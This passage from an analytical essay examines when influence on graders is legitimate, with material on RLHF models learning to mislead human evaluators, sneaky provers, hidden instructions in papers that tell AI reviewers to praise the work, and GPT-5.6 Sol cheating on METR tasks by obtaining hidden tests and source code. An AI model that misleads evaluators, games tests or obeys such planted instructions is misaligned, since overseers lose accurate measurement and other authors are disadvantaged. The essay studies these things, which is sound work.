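To find out, researchers would take proofs whose correctness they already know, apply the same technique to right and wrong ones, and see how often graders pass each kind. If $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the chances that a right and a wrong proof pass, the quantity of interest is

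$$D = \Delta p_{\text{right}} - \Delta p_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the technique causes. A technique passes the test if $D$ is positive. Here are some invented figures:

| Technique | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | |
| Clearer explanation | 90% | 20% | +40 points |
| Flattery | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Confident tone | 80% | 55% | −5 points |
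| Hidden demand for full marks | 100% | 100% | −30 points |

This test is related to the test of whether a mark depends on the facts, but it applies to a technique over many pieces of work and compares the same work with and without the technique. Flattery fails because it helps a wrong proof as much as a right one, so nobody has to decide whether it is covert.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

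The most direct evidence on this comparison comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

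For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, which are trained to predict human judgements. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

After training, people approved more of the models' output and made more mistakes in judging it, but the output was hardly more often correct. If we treat correctness as unchanged, we can roughly estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers and how much to right ones. Each newly approved wrong answer adds one approval and one error, while each newly approved right answer adds one approval and removes one error. The increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors.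 Subtracting the change in errors from the change in approvals and halving the result gives the increase in approved right answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | Change in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers | Change in approved right answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
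| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8.4 points | +1.0 point |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.4 points | about 0 |

Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers, so this training fails the comparison badly. (The last two columns are estimates, since correctness did rise slightly.)

Wen and colleagues found several reasons in the evaluators' comments. The trained models invented better statistics and quotations, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs had more tangled logic, so evaluators could no longer follow the code and had to test it. In one case, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier, more readable program had passed 58.3% of the full set, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

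The evaluators spent as much time as before on the passages and slightly more on the programs, so they weren't simply getting careless. When models were rewarded for true correctness instead, they became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose far less. But the evaluators had little time, the models were small by today's standards, and the reward for programs imitated human checking without using human ratings. The results show that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often that happens in current systems.

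The researchers also tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than guessing on their own models. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading work that no one intended.

The problem remains when an AI grader replaces the human. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested whether language models still recognise false claims when shown fabricated evidence for those claims. On the hardest of three sets, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.3% without the evidence to 38.8% after one round of fabrication and 24.6% after five. These figures cover only false claims. We would also need to know how much the same kind of evidence raises belief in true ones, since a judge that becomes more trusting of all claims is less worrying than one that becomes more trusting of false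 claims in particular.

### Training authors whose work people can check

Researchers have also tried to train models to explain themselves in ways that help right answers and not wrong ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, start from two conditions:

- **Completeness.** A helpful author, the *prover*, produces correct solutions, and the checker, or *verifier*, accepts them.
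- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

These are strict versions of what the comparison asks for. In practice, the researchers looked for provers and verifiers that mostly satisfy them.

The researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small language model as the verifier, then a much larger one as the prover. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from both kinds of solution.

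Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. People given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. When the researchers instead rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People also judged them less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model gives up to remain checkable a *legibility tax*.

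Their training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. Its mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. So learning to write in a checkable style does not by itself make an author safe. The helpful prover's explanations were useful because it was rewarded only when its answer was right, which requires someone to know the answer. Training with a verifier as large as the prover, or one ten thousand times smaller, produced solutions that were hard to check.

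*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the two jobs to separate models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the fixed solution so that a verifier can check it. This matches the clearer explanation in the proof series. The translator can't raise the mark by improving the mathematics, and in the game's ideal outcome its rewriting is both faithful and checkable. The experiments suggest that the system can make solutions easier to follow without getting fewer answers right, but this still needs a proper test with human readers.

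### Preferences without reasons

Even a grader who makes no mistakes can teach a model a misleading lesson. In RLHF, an annotator often sees two answers and records which one she prefers, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows what can happen if a model's better answers also share an irrelevant feature.

Researchers trained a small model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human annotators' rankings showed the same pattern, with 36.05% and 1.31%. After further training on these preferences, the share of the model's answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to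 nearly 100%.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1, the original judge, chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings chose the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. The word would pass as harmless if we applied the comparison only to GPT-4.1, but it fails when we apply the comparison to the reward model, because it tends to raise the reward whatever the quality of the answer. The reward model is part of the measuring channel, so researchers have to test it as well as the judge it imitates.

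A clean reward model doesn't fully solve the problem either. The researchers took four existing reward models that gave higher scores to answers without "AI", and used them to pick the best of several answers from the same model. The chosen answers still mentioned "AI" more often as the number of candidates grew, because the better answers contained the word. The scores measured quality correctly, but selecting by them still spread the bias. The same method also amplified sexist claims, expressions of a wish for self-preservation, and praise for brands such as Tesla.

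The effect depends on the link between quality and bias. When the researchers made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias didn't grow. But a weak link was enough to make it grow, and so was a preference dataset in which only 5% of the pairs favoured the biased answer. With three reward models designed to resist such errors, the bias either reached 100% or stayed lower but with much smaller gains in quality.

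"Tampering" is a strong word for this. Hahm and colleagues distinguish it from reward tampering, in which a model seeks more reward. As far as the experiment shows, their model wasn't doing that, because they had built the link between quality and bias into it. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Still, someone could deliberately use the method to make a model promote a brand, and no individual preference in the record would be wrong.

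### Limits of the comparison

To compare right and wrong work, we have to know which is which. We can tell for school mathematics, but an examination board needs graders most for work that nobody has yet checked. The board would have to run the comparison on old proofs and assume that the results carry over to new ones. For policy proposals like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, there may be no right answer, and we can test only the factual claims people make when discussing them.

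The choice of wrong solutions also affects the test. A diagram might expose calculation errors but hide an error of its own. A style that honest authors use may pass at first and fail once dishonest authors learn to copy it. Testing with ordinary mistakes is therefore too easy. The sneaky provers are a better model because they write wrong solutions that are meant to be accepted.

The measured effect of a confident tone also depends on how we run the comparison. If we make all authors sound confident, the grader can't use tone to tell right proofs from wrong ones, and the tone may help wrong proofs more than right ones. If we let authors choose their tone, those with right proofs may sound confident more often, and a grader who considers tone may do better than one who ignores it. We need the first experiment to decide whether an author may use a confident tone in a proof he hasn't checked,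 because it measures how the tone affects the grader. The second measures what a grader can infer about the author from the tone.

The scale can affect the verdict too. Suppose a technique raises the share of right proofs that pass from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong ones from 30% to 40%. It helps wrong proofs more in percentage points, so it fails. But it halves the share of right proofs that the grader rejects, and she still rejects most of the wrong ones. A university that would much rather admit a weak student than turn away a good one might want authors to use it.

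A technique can pass the comparison and still be unacceptable, like a threat that makes a grader check every line, or a bribe to spend the whole weekend on one paper. An examination board can use the comparison to identify techniques that make marks less trustworthy, but it must also decide what candidates may do to a grader.

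## When people disagree about which influences are allowed

When an examination board sets rules for how candidates may influence a grader, candidates, graders and universities will want different rules. Chatbot developers, teachers, scientists and universities have all had similar disputes, in which they largely agreed about how something influenced a measurement but not about whether it should have been allowed to. Better experiments won't settle such a dispute if everyone already agrees about what happened.

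### Length and layout in rankings of chatbots

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an automated judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Both models answer the same 805 instructions. For each one, the judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the chatbot's answer, and the average is the chatbot's *win rate*. The test's creators did not adjust for length at first, because human raters in their data had a similar preference for long answers. But once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard, longer answers became an easy way to move up. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

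They therefore ask what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. In their causal graph, the choice of chatbot affects the judge directly, through the quality of the answer, and indirectly, through its length. They want only the direct part. To estimate it, they fit a formula to the judge's past preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

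Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the chatbot and the baseline. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ let it affect the two models differently. The difference in length between their answers is $\Delta$, its standard deviation is $s$, and $\phi$ is how much length matters. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average over the instructions.

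Suppose a chatbot is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If $\phi = 1$ and we leave out the instruction term, its win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or about 59%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 40%.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. GPT-4's June 2023 version, which wrote short answers, rose 20places, and Guanaco-13B fell 12. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With a p-value of 0.07, the increase could still be due to chance.

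The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly every answer to a few characters, leaving whole only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The formula would then treat the losses as an effect of short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

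Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. Visitors to the site see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The standard method gives each chatbot a strength $\beta$ and assumes that chatbot A beats chatbot B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for style:

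$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right).$$

Each $z_k$ compares the two answers on one feature, either their length or their number of headings, lists or bold passages. For length, it is the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates each chatbot's strength with style accounted for. It also estimates how much each feature sways voters, and length swayed them most.

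When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

It is still unclear whether a good answer should get credit for being long. Someone who asks how to repair a bicycle wants all the steps, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph. Both adjustments can take away credit that such an answer deserves. Suppose a judge counts only useful points, and each point takes 50 words. Longer answers will win more often, so the formula will attribute the wins to length and remove them from the corrected score, even though no answer was padded. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a worked chain of reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They hope to run randomised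 trials to separate the two effects.

Trials would show how much of the preference for long answers comes from their content, but not how long an answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no definite expected length, and finds that a model's corrected AlpacaEval score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper proposes putting a length limit in the instruction to make clear what the user wants.

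The better match with Chatbot Arena doesn't settle the disagreement either. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena's votes a "silver standard", but those voters liked length too. The higher correlation suggests that the automated judge gave length more weight than people did, which is a good reason to correct the judge, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to care about length. Separately, *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that automated judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model is aligned, which is evidence against trusting them on such things.

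The practice has since spread to other features. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis in an answer and its emotional tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena repeats the earlier caveat that positive answers may tend to be better, even though tone looks more like decoration than length does. The votes alone don't show whether a feature belongs to the target or the channel, so someone has to decide this for each new feature.

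### Preparing pupils for a test

Teachers have argued about this for much longer. Nearly everyone accepts teaching the subject and rejects handing out the questions beforehand, but much ordinary test preparation lies in between. Mehrens (1989), in *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests*, sets out a scale that he devised with Kaminski. In slightly shortened form, its seven points are:

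1. Teach the school district's objectives without looking at what the tests cover.
2. Teach test-taking skills.
3. Teach objectives chosen by looking at a variety of standardised tests.
4. Teach objectives that match those of the test the pupils will take.
5. Do the same, with practice in the format of the test's questions.
6. Practise on a published parallel form of the test.
7. Practise on the test itself.

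Mehrens and Kaminski consider the first point always ethical and the last two never ethical. Most people accept teaching test-taking skills. The boundary therefore falls somewhere between points 3 and 5, and they say its exact place depends on what people want to infer from the scores.

To see why, suppose a district wants pupils to learn 100 skills and a test samples 20 of them. A class has mastered half the tested skills and half the others, and its teacher has time to teach ten more. If she picks them without regard to the test, about two will be on it, so her pupils will know 60% of the syllabus and score about 60%. If she picks the ten tested skills they lack, they will still know 60% of the syllabus but score 100%.

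Her pupils learn ten skills under either plan, so we can't distinguish the plans by whether the pupils improved. Whether the score of 100% is misleading depends on who reads it. An employer who needs exactly those 20 skills can correctly conclude that the pupils have them. But parents moving to another district want to know how their child will do on the whole syllabus, and the score will badly mislead them. Mehrens thinks most people read scores as those parents do, so for typical purposes he draws the line between points 3 and 4. He still allows some time for test-taking skills, because a pupil who knows the answer but misunderstands the answer sheet gets a score that is too low. Teaching those skills is clarification, in the terms used earlier.

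Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classify test preparation by whether it produces meaningful score gains. They expect meaningful gains when teachers spend more time teaching, work harder or teach more effectively. Cheating only inflates scores. Three other responses can produce either meaningful gains or inflated scores: moving class time from one topic to another, matching lessons to the test's standards, and coaching pupils on details of the test itself.

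The two schemes differ most over the teacher who drops a topic to make room for one that is on the test. Mehrens's scale rates her lessons by how closely they follow the test. Koretz and colleagues also consider what she dropped. Little is lost if nobody who uses the scores cares about that topic, but if people assume her pupils know it, the scores are inflated, even though the pupils did learn what she taught instead. Mehrens and Kaminski call practices ethical or unethical, whereas classifying them by validity lets us call a score misleading without blaming the teacher, who may have done nothing wrong.

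### Instructions that only a machine would read

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 research papers, most of them in computer science, that contained hidden instructions to AI systems. Their lead authors were at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny print, and told any AI system reading the paper to review it favourably or leave out its faults. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 papers and sorts the instructions into four types, from a plain request for praise to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper.

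Nobody disputed what the hidden instructions were for. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called his team's instructions inappropriate and said they would withdraw the paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended his, saying that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI and that the hidden text was a check on lazy reviewers who did so anyway.

Another author made the same defence to the computer scientist Nil Mamano, who reports it in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The author believed that a chatbot had written an earlier review that led to the rejection of one of his papers, and the editors hadn't replaced the reviewer. He compared his instruction to hot sauce in a packed lunch that a colleague keeps stealing, since neither harms anyone unless someone breaks the rules.

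Putting hot sauce in food to catch a thief shows why a trap can be fair, but the food's owner gains no advantage over anyone else. A hidden instruction to praise a paper helps its author at the expense of others competing for a place at the conference. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects the defence that such prompts are traps because they consistently served their authors. The defence is even weaker where reviewers may use AI. Elsevier bans its use, but Springer Nature permits some, so the same instruction could mislead a reviewer who had followed every rule.

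Mamano asked whether the author had considered a less self-serving instruction, such as one to refuse the review or supply a recipe for risotto. The author replied that a careless reviewer would notice that and work around it. That is a fair objection to recipes, but hidden text can also tell the AI system to insert a harmless phrase or a made-up citation, which exposes the reviewer without alerting him or improving the verdict.

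The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) considers it misconduct to hide an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable review, but acceptable to hide one to detect AI use (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The organisers answered the defence that reviewers aren't supposed to use AI anyway by pointing out that an author who offers a bribe does wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes.

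The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reached a similar verdict by treating the practice as collusion, which its code of ethics already covered. Under ICLR's 2026 policy, an author who hides such an instruction has attempted to collude, and if the instruction produces a good review, the reviewer is responsible too. Collusion usually implies that both parties know they are taking part. The reviewer here doesn't know, but the policy holds reviewers responsible for whatever their AI tools write.

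### When the organisers hide the instructions

ICML's organisers then used hidden instructions themselves. For the 2026 conference, they let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban, or had said they would accept either policy, had to follow the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is less than one in ten billion.

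The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. People checked each one by hand, in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had written one of these reviews.

Causally, the organisers' watermark hardly differs from what authors did in 2025. In both cases, hidden text passed from the file through a language model into the review, so a ban on that path would also ban the watermark. The cases differ because the organisers' phrases didn't push the verdict in either direction, and because the organisers were responsible for the reviewing and were enforcing a rule the reviewers had accepted.

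Even so, a hidden instruction meant only to detect AI use can alter the outcome. The organisers of another conference, NeurIPS, adopted the method in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the text because he sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed his decision only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. When reviewers ask, the organisers tell them not to penalise the authors, but this can't help when a reviewer draws the same conclusion and tells no one.

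Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing needs. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers fed up with copied and pasted reviews. But he isn't neutral about his own scheme, and nobody seems to have surveyed the reviewers. Counting how many reviewers were caught won't resolve this disagreement.

### Sex, department and admission to Berkeley

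Discrimination is the area where people have most thoroughly debated which causal paths to allow. Anyone who asks whether an admissions decision was fair to women has to decide which causal paths from sex to the decision are acceptable, and the owner of a measurement has to make the same kind of choice. Discrimination differs from tampering in that applicants don't choose their sex to get a better result.

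The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) analysed in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The figures for its six largest departments are the best known:

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
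|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women did about as well as men in most departments and much better in department A. They did worse overall because half the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into.

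The causal graph has an arrow from *Sex* to *Admission* and a path from *Sex* through *Department* to *Admission*. If we assume that no hidden factor distorts the comparison, we can work out how much of the gap comes through each. If the women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the men's rates, the six departments would have admitted 555 women. They actually admitted 557, so practically the whole gap of 14 percentage points came through the choice of department.

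The result changes if we start from the men. If the men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rates, about 52% of them would have got in instead of 45%, because so many applied to department A, where women did best. The paths interact here as they did when flattery was worth more for a better proof. Neither calculation shows a direct effect against women, which is consistent with Bickel and colleagues' conclusion that there was a small bias in women's favour across the university.

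That conclusion could be wrong if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, because equal rates of admission would then conceal discrimination. More data on the applicants could settle this factual question, but not whether it is fair for sex to affect admission through the choice of department.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, build that judgement into their definition of discrimination. They call a variable *resolving* if sex influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some causal path from sex reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only the direct arrow from sex to admission counts, and the six departments appear to treat women fairly or slightly favourably. If it isn't, the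 whole gap counts as unresolved discrimination. They also prove that, even after people have chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on observed data can always detect unresolved discrimination, because different causal graphs can produce the same data.

Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, applies the idea to individuals. She defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different along the unfair paths only. If department C rejected a woman and only the direct arrow is unfair, we ask whether the department would have admitted her as a man. If the path through department is unfair as well, we also have to ask where she would have applied as a man, which is much harder to know. Chiappa's method corrects the information that comes through the unfair paths and keeps the rest, so a designer needn't discard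 everything that sex affects.

Both methods take the list of unfair paths as given. One person may say that the applicants chose their departments freely and that a department with few places must turn many people away. Another may reply, as Bickel and colleagues do, that girls' upbringing and schooling had steered them towards crowded fields with less money. The two may agree on every arrow and every number in the table and still disagree about whether a university should answer for what happened to applicants before they applied.

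The graph can also hide deliberate discrimination. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac imagine a college that lowers the admission rate in some departments because women prefer them. The path still runs from sex through department to admission, and applicants still choose freely, but few people would call the path fair. Anyone judging it therefore has to know why the admission rates differ, which the graph doesn't show.

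The Berkeley case also shows a limit of the criterion of intended paths. If a university meant to prefer men and built that preference into its scoring, the direct arrow from sex to admission would be an intended path. The decision would meet the criterion because it came about exactly as the university intended.

### Who has the authority to decide

That example is a reason not to leave every decision to the people who set up a measurement. They are the obvious people to decide, because they know what they wanted to find out and someone has to apply a single rule to everyone. That is why conference organisers can forbid hidden instructions, just as an examiner can forbid notes. But an organisation with the authority to choose what it measures still has duties to the people it measures, and a university that prefers men is unfair even if it announces the preference.

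The people being measured know things that the measurer may overlook, such as how often chatbots write the reviews. The author with the hot sauce had a real grievance, and the editors had done nothing about it. But he was the wrong person to decide the remedy. He chose one that harmed other authors, and he did it in secret, without asking even his co-authors.

People's consent is a better basis for a rule than their private judgement. ICML's reviewers had either picked the ban on language models or said they could accept it, so Agarwal and colleagues could enforce it without judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews, and they say explicitly that they make no such judgement. Consent counts for less when people have no real alternative. An applicant who needs a degree will accept whatever admissions rule she finds, so her application is little evidence that the rule is fair.

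When a dispute is about what a reading means, the people who rely on the result have the strongest claim to settle it. Mehrens considers preparation legitimate as long as parents and others can still draw correct conclusions from the result. But these people want different things, like Armstrong's tester and inspector, who press the same button for different purposes. A programmer may want short answers from a chatbot, while a student may want long ones.

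Disagreements about rankings are easy to accommodate. LMArena can publish one list with style controlled and another without, and let each reader use the one that suits her. But admission to a degree course or a conference requires a single decision. The woman whom department C turned down either gets in or doesn't, so people who disagree about the permitted paths have to settle on one answer. It is therefore more important in admissions than in rankings that applicants, and not just the university, have some say in choosing that answer.

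### Rules in advance and judgements afterwards

The hidden instructions also show that it matters when people decide which influences are allowed. The conference that rejected the hot-sauce author's paper had no explicit rule against what he did, and he says he learned it was a problem only when the rejection called it scientific misconduct. The organisers could fairly answer that a ban on manipulating reviewers covers tricks nobody had thought of, much as a request for a children's game excludes gambling. He also made the text invisible to human readers, which suggests that he didn't expect them to approve, although a trap would have to be hidden too. But accusing him of misconduct was harsh, because other researchers were openly recommending the practice online and no conference had yet ruled on it.

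Authors have since had clearer notice. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* defines prompt injection as text inserted to manipulate a language model, forbids it, and warns that the penalty may be rejection of all the author's submissions, whether or not every co-author knew. That last provision is hard on a co-author who never saw the white text, but it gives every author a reason to check the file, and it means the organisers don't have to find out who knew what.

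Applying written rules also takes judgement. Taken literally, the ban on prompt injection could also apply to an author who only wanted to find out whether a reviewer was using AI. On 14 February 2026, ICML said in a note added to its reviewer instructions that it would not penalise such papers. Authors had already submitted their papers by 28 January, so the note spared those who had risked including a detection phrase but came too late for honest authors who had left one out for fear of the rule.

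Organisers can publish what they forbid, but if they also reveal how they detect it, reviewers can avoid getting caught. ICML's method was public for almost the whole reviewing period, and Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its hidden instructions in detail so that they would keep working. Both conferences had told reviewers what they could and couldn't do with AI, which is what reviewers need to know to behave well.

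A late judgement is harsh largely because of the penalty. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, they lowered the rank of chatbots whose developers had broken no rule, but they didn't have to accuse anyone. A conference that discovers a new trick could likewise throw out the affected review, find another reviewer, and only accuse authors of misconduct if they use the trick after the conference has published a rule against it.

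## How AI evaluators and developers decide what counts as cheating

An evaluator who catches an AI model cheating has to decide how to count the run, and that decision can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, put its main capability estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

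METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

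METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model obtained information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but this time it also worked out what would happen if it didn't:

| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
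|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how the estimates can end up so far apart. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 8 hours and ten at tasks that take 16:

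| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops from 60% on 8-hour tasks to 30% on 16-hour tasks. It passes 50% a third of the way through that doubling, at $8 \times 2^{1/3}$, or about 10 hours. If we discard the cheating runs, the rate drops only from 75% to 60%. At that pace it would reach 50% after another two-thirds of a doubling, at about 25 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% at both lengths, so we can't estimate a horizon.

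Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while discarding the run assumes that, without the shortcut, the model would have done about as well as in its other runs. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that coding models typically tried to solve hard problems honestly and began looking for the answer elsewhere when they got stuck. If GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, discarding its cheating runs mostly removes runs that were about to fail, which makes METR's 71-hour estimate too high. But a model may also take a shortcut on a task it could have finished honestly, in which case counting the run as a failure makes the 11.3-hour estimate too low.

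How evaluators classify cheating runs matters less when cheating is rare. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks. Reclassifying those runs could change the overall success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for a newer model, so it is unclear whether it will keep its usual rule.

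### Written rules and the evaluator's intent

Under METR's definition, a model cheats if it does better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar definition in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, where a model cheats if it does something that is out of scope or that the rules explicitly forbid, to reach its goal through a shortcut the task wasn't meant to permit. AISI adds that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

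Both definitions combine written rules, which may have gaps, with a judgement about what the evaluators expected.

CAISI, a government body, goes further towards treating tampering on its own tests as relative to what the measurer intended. Its evaluators explain in NIST's *Background* that they don't limit cheating to breaches of explicit rules or try to work out whether the model understood what they wanted. If a model finds an unintended solution, the test may not be measuring what they think it is, whatever the model understood. Counting such solutions as successes would also disadvantage models that follow the instructions more closely.

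Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two types. In *grader gaming*, a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In *solution contamination*, it finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. They found successful contamination in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and at least 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified.

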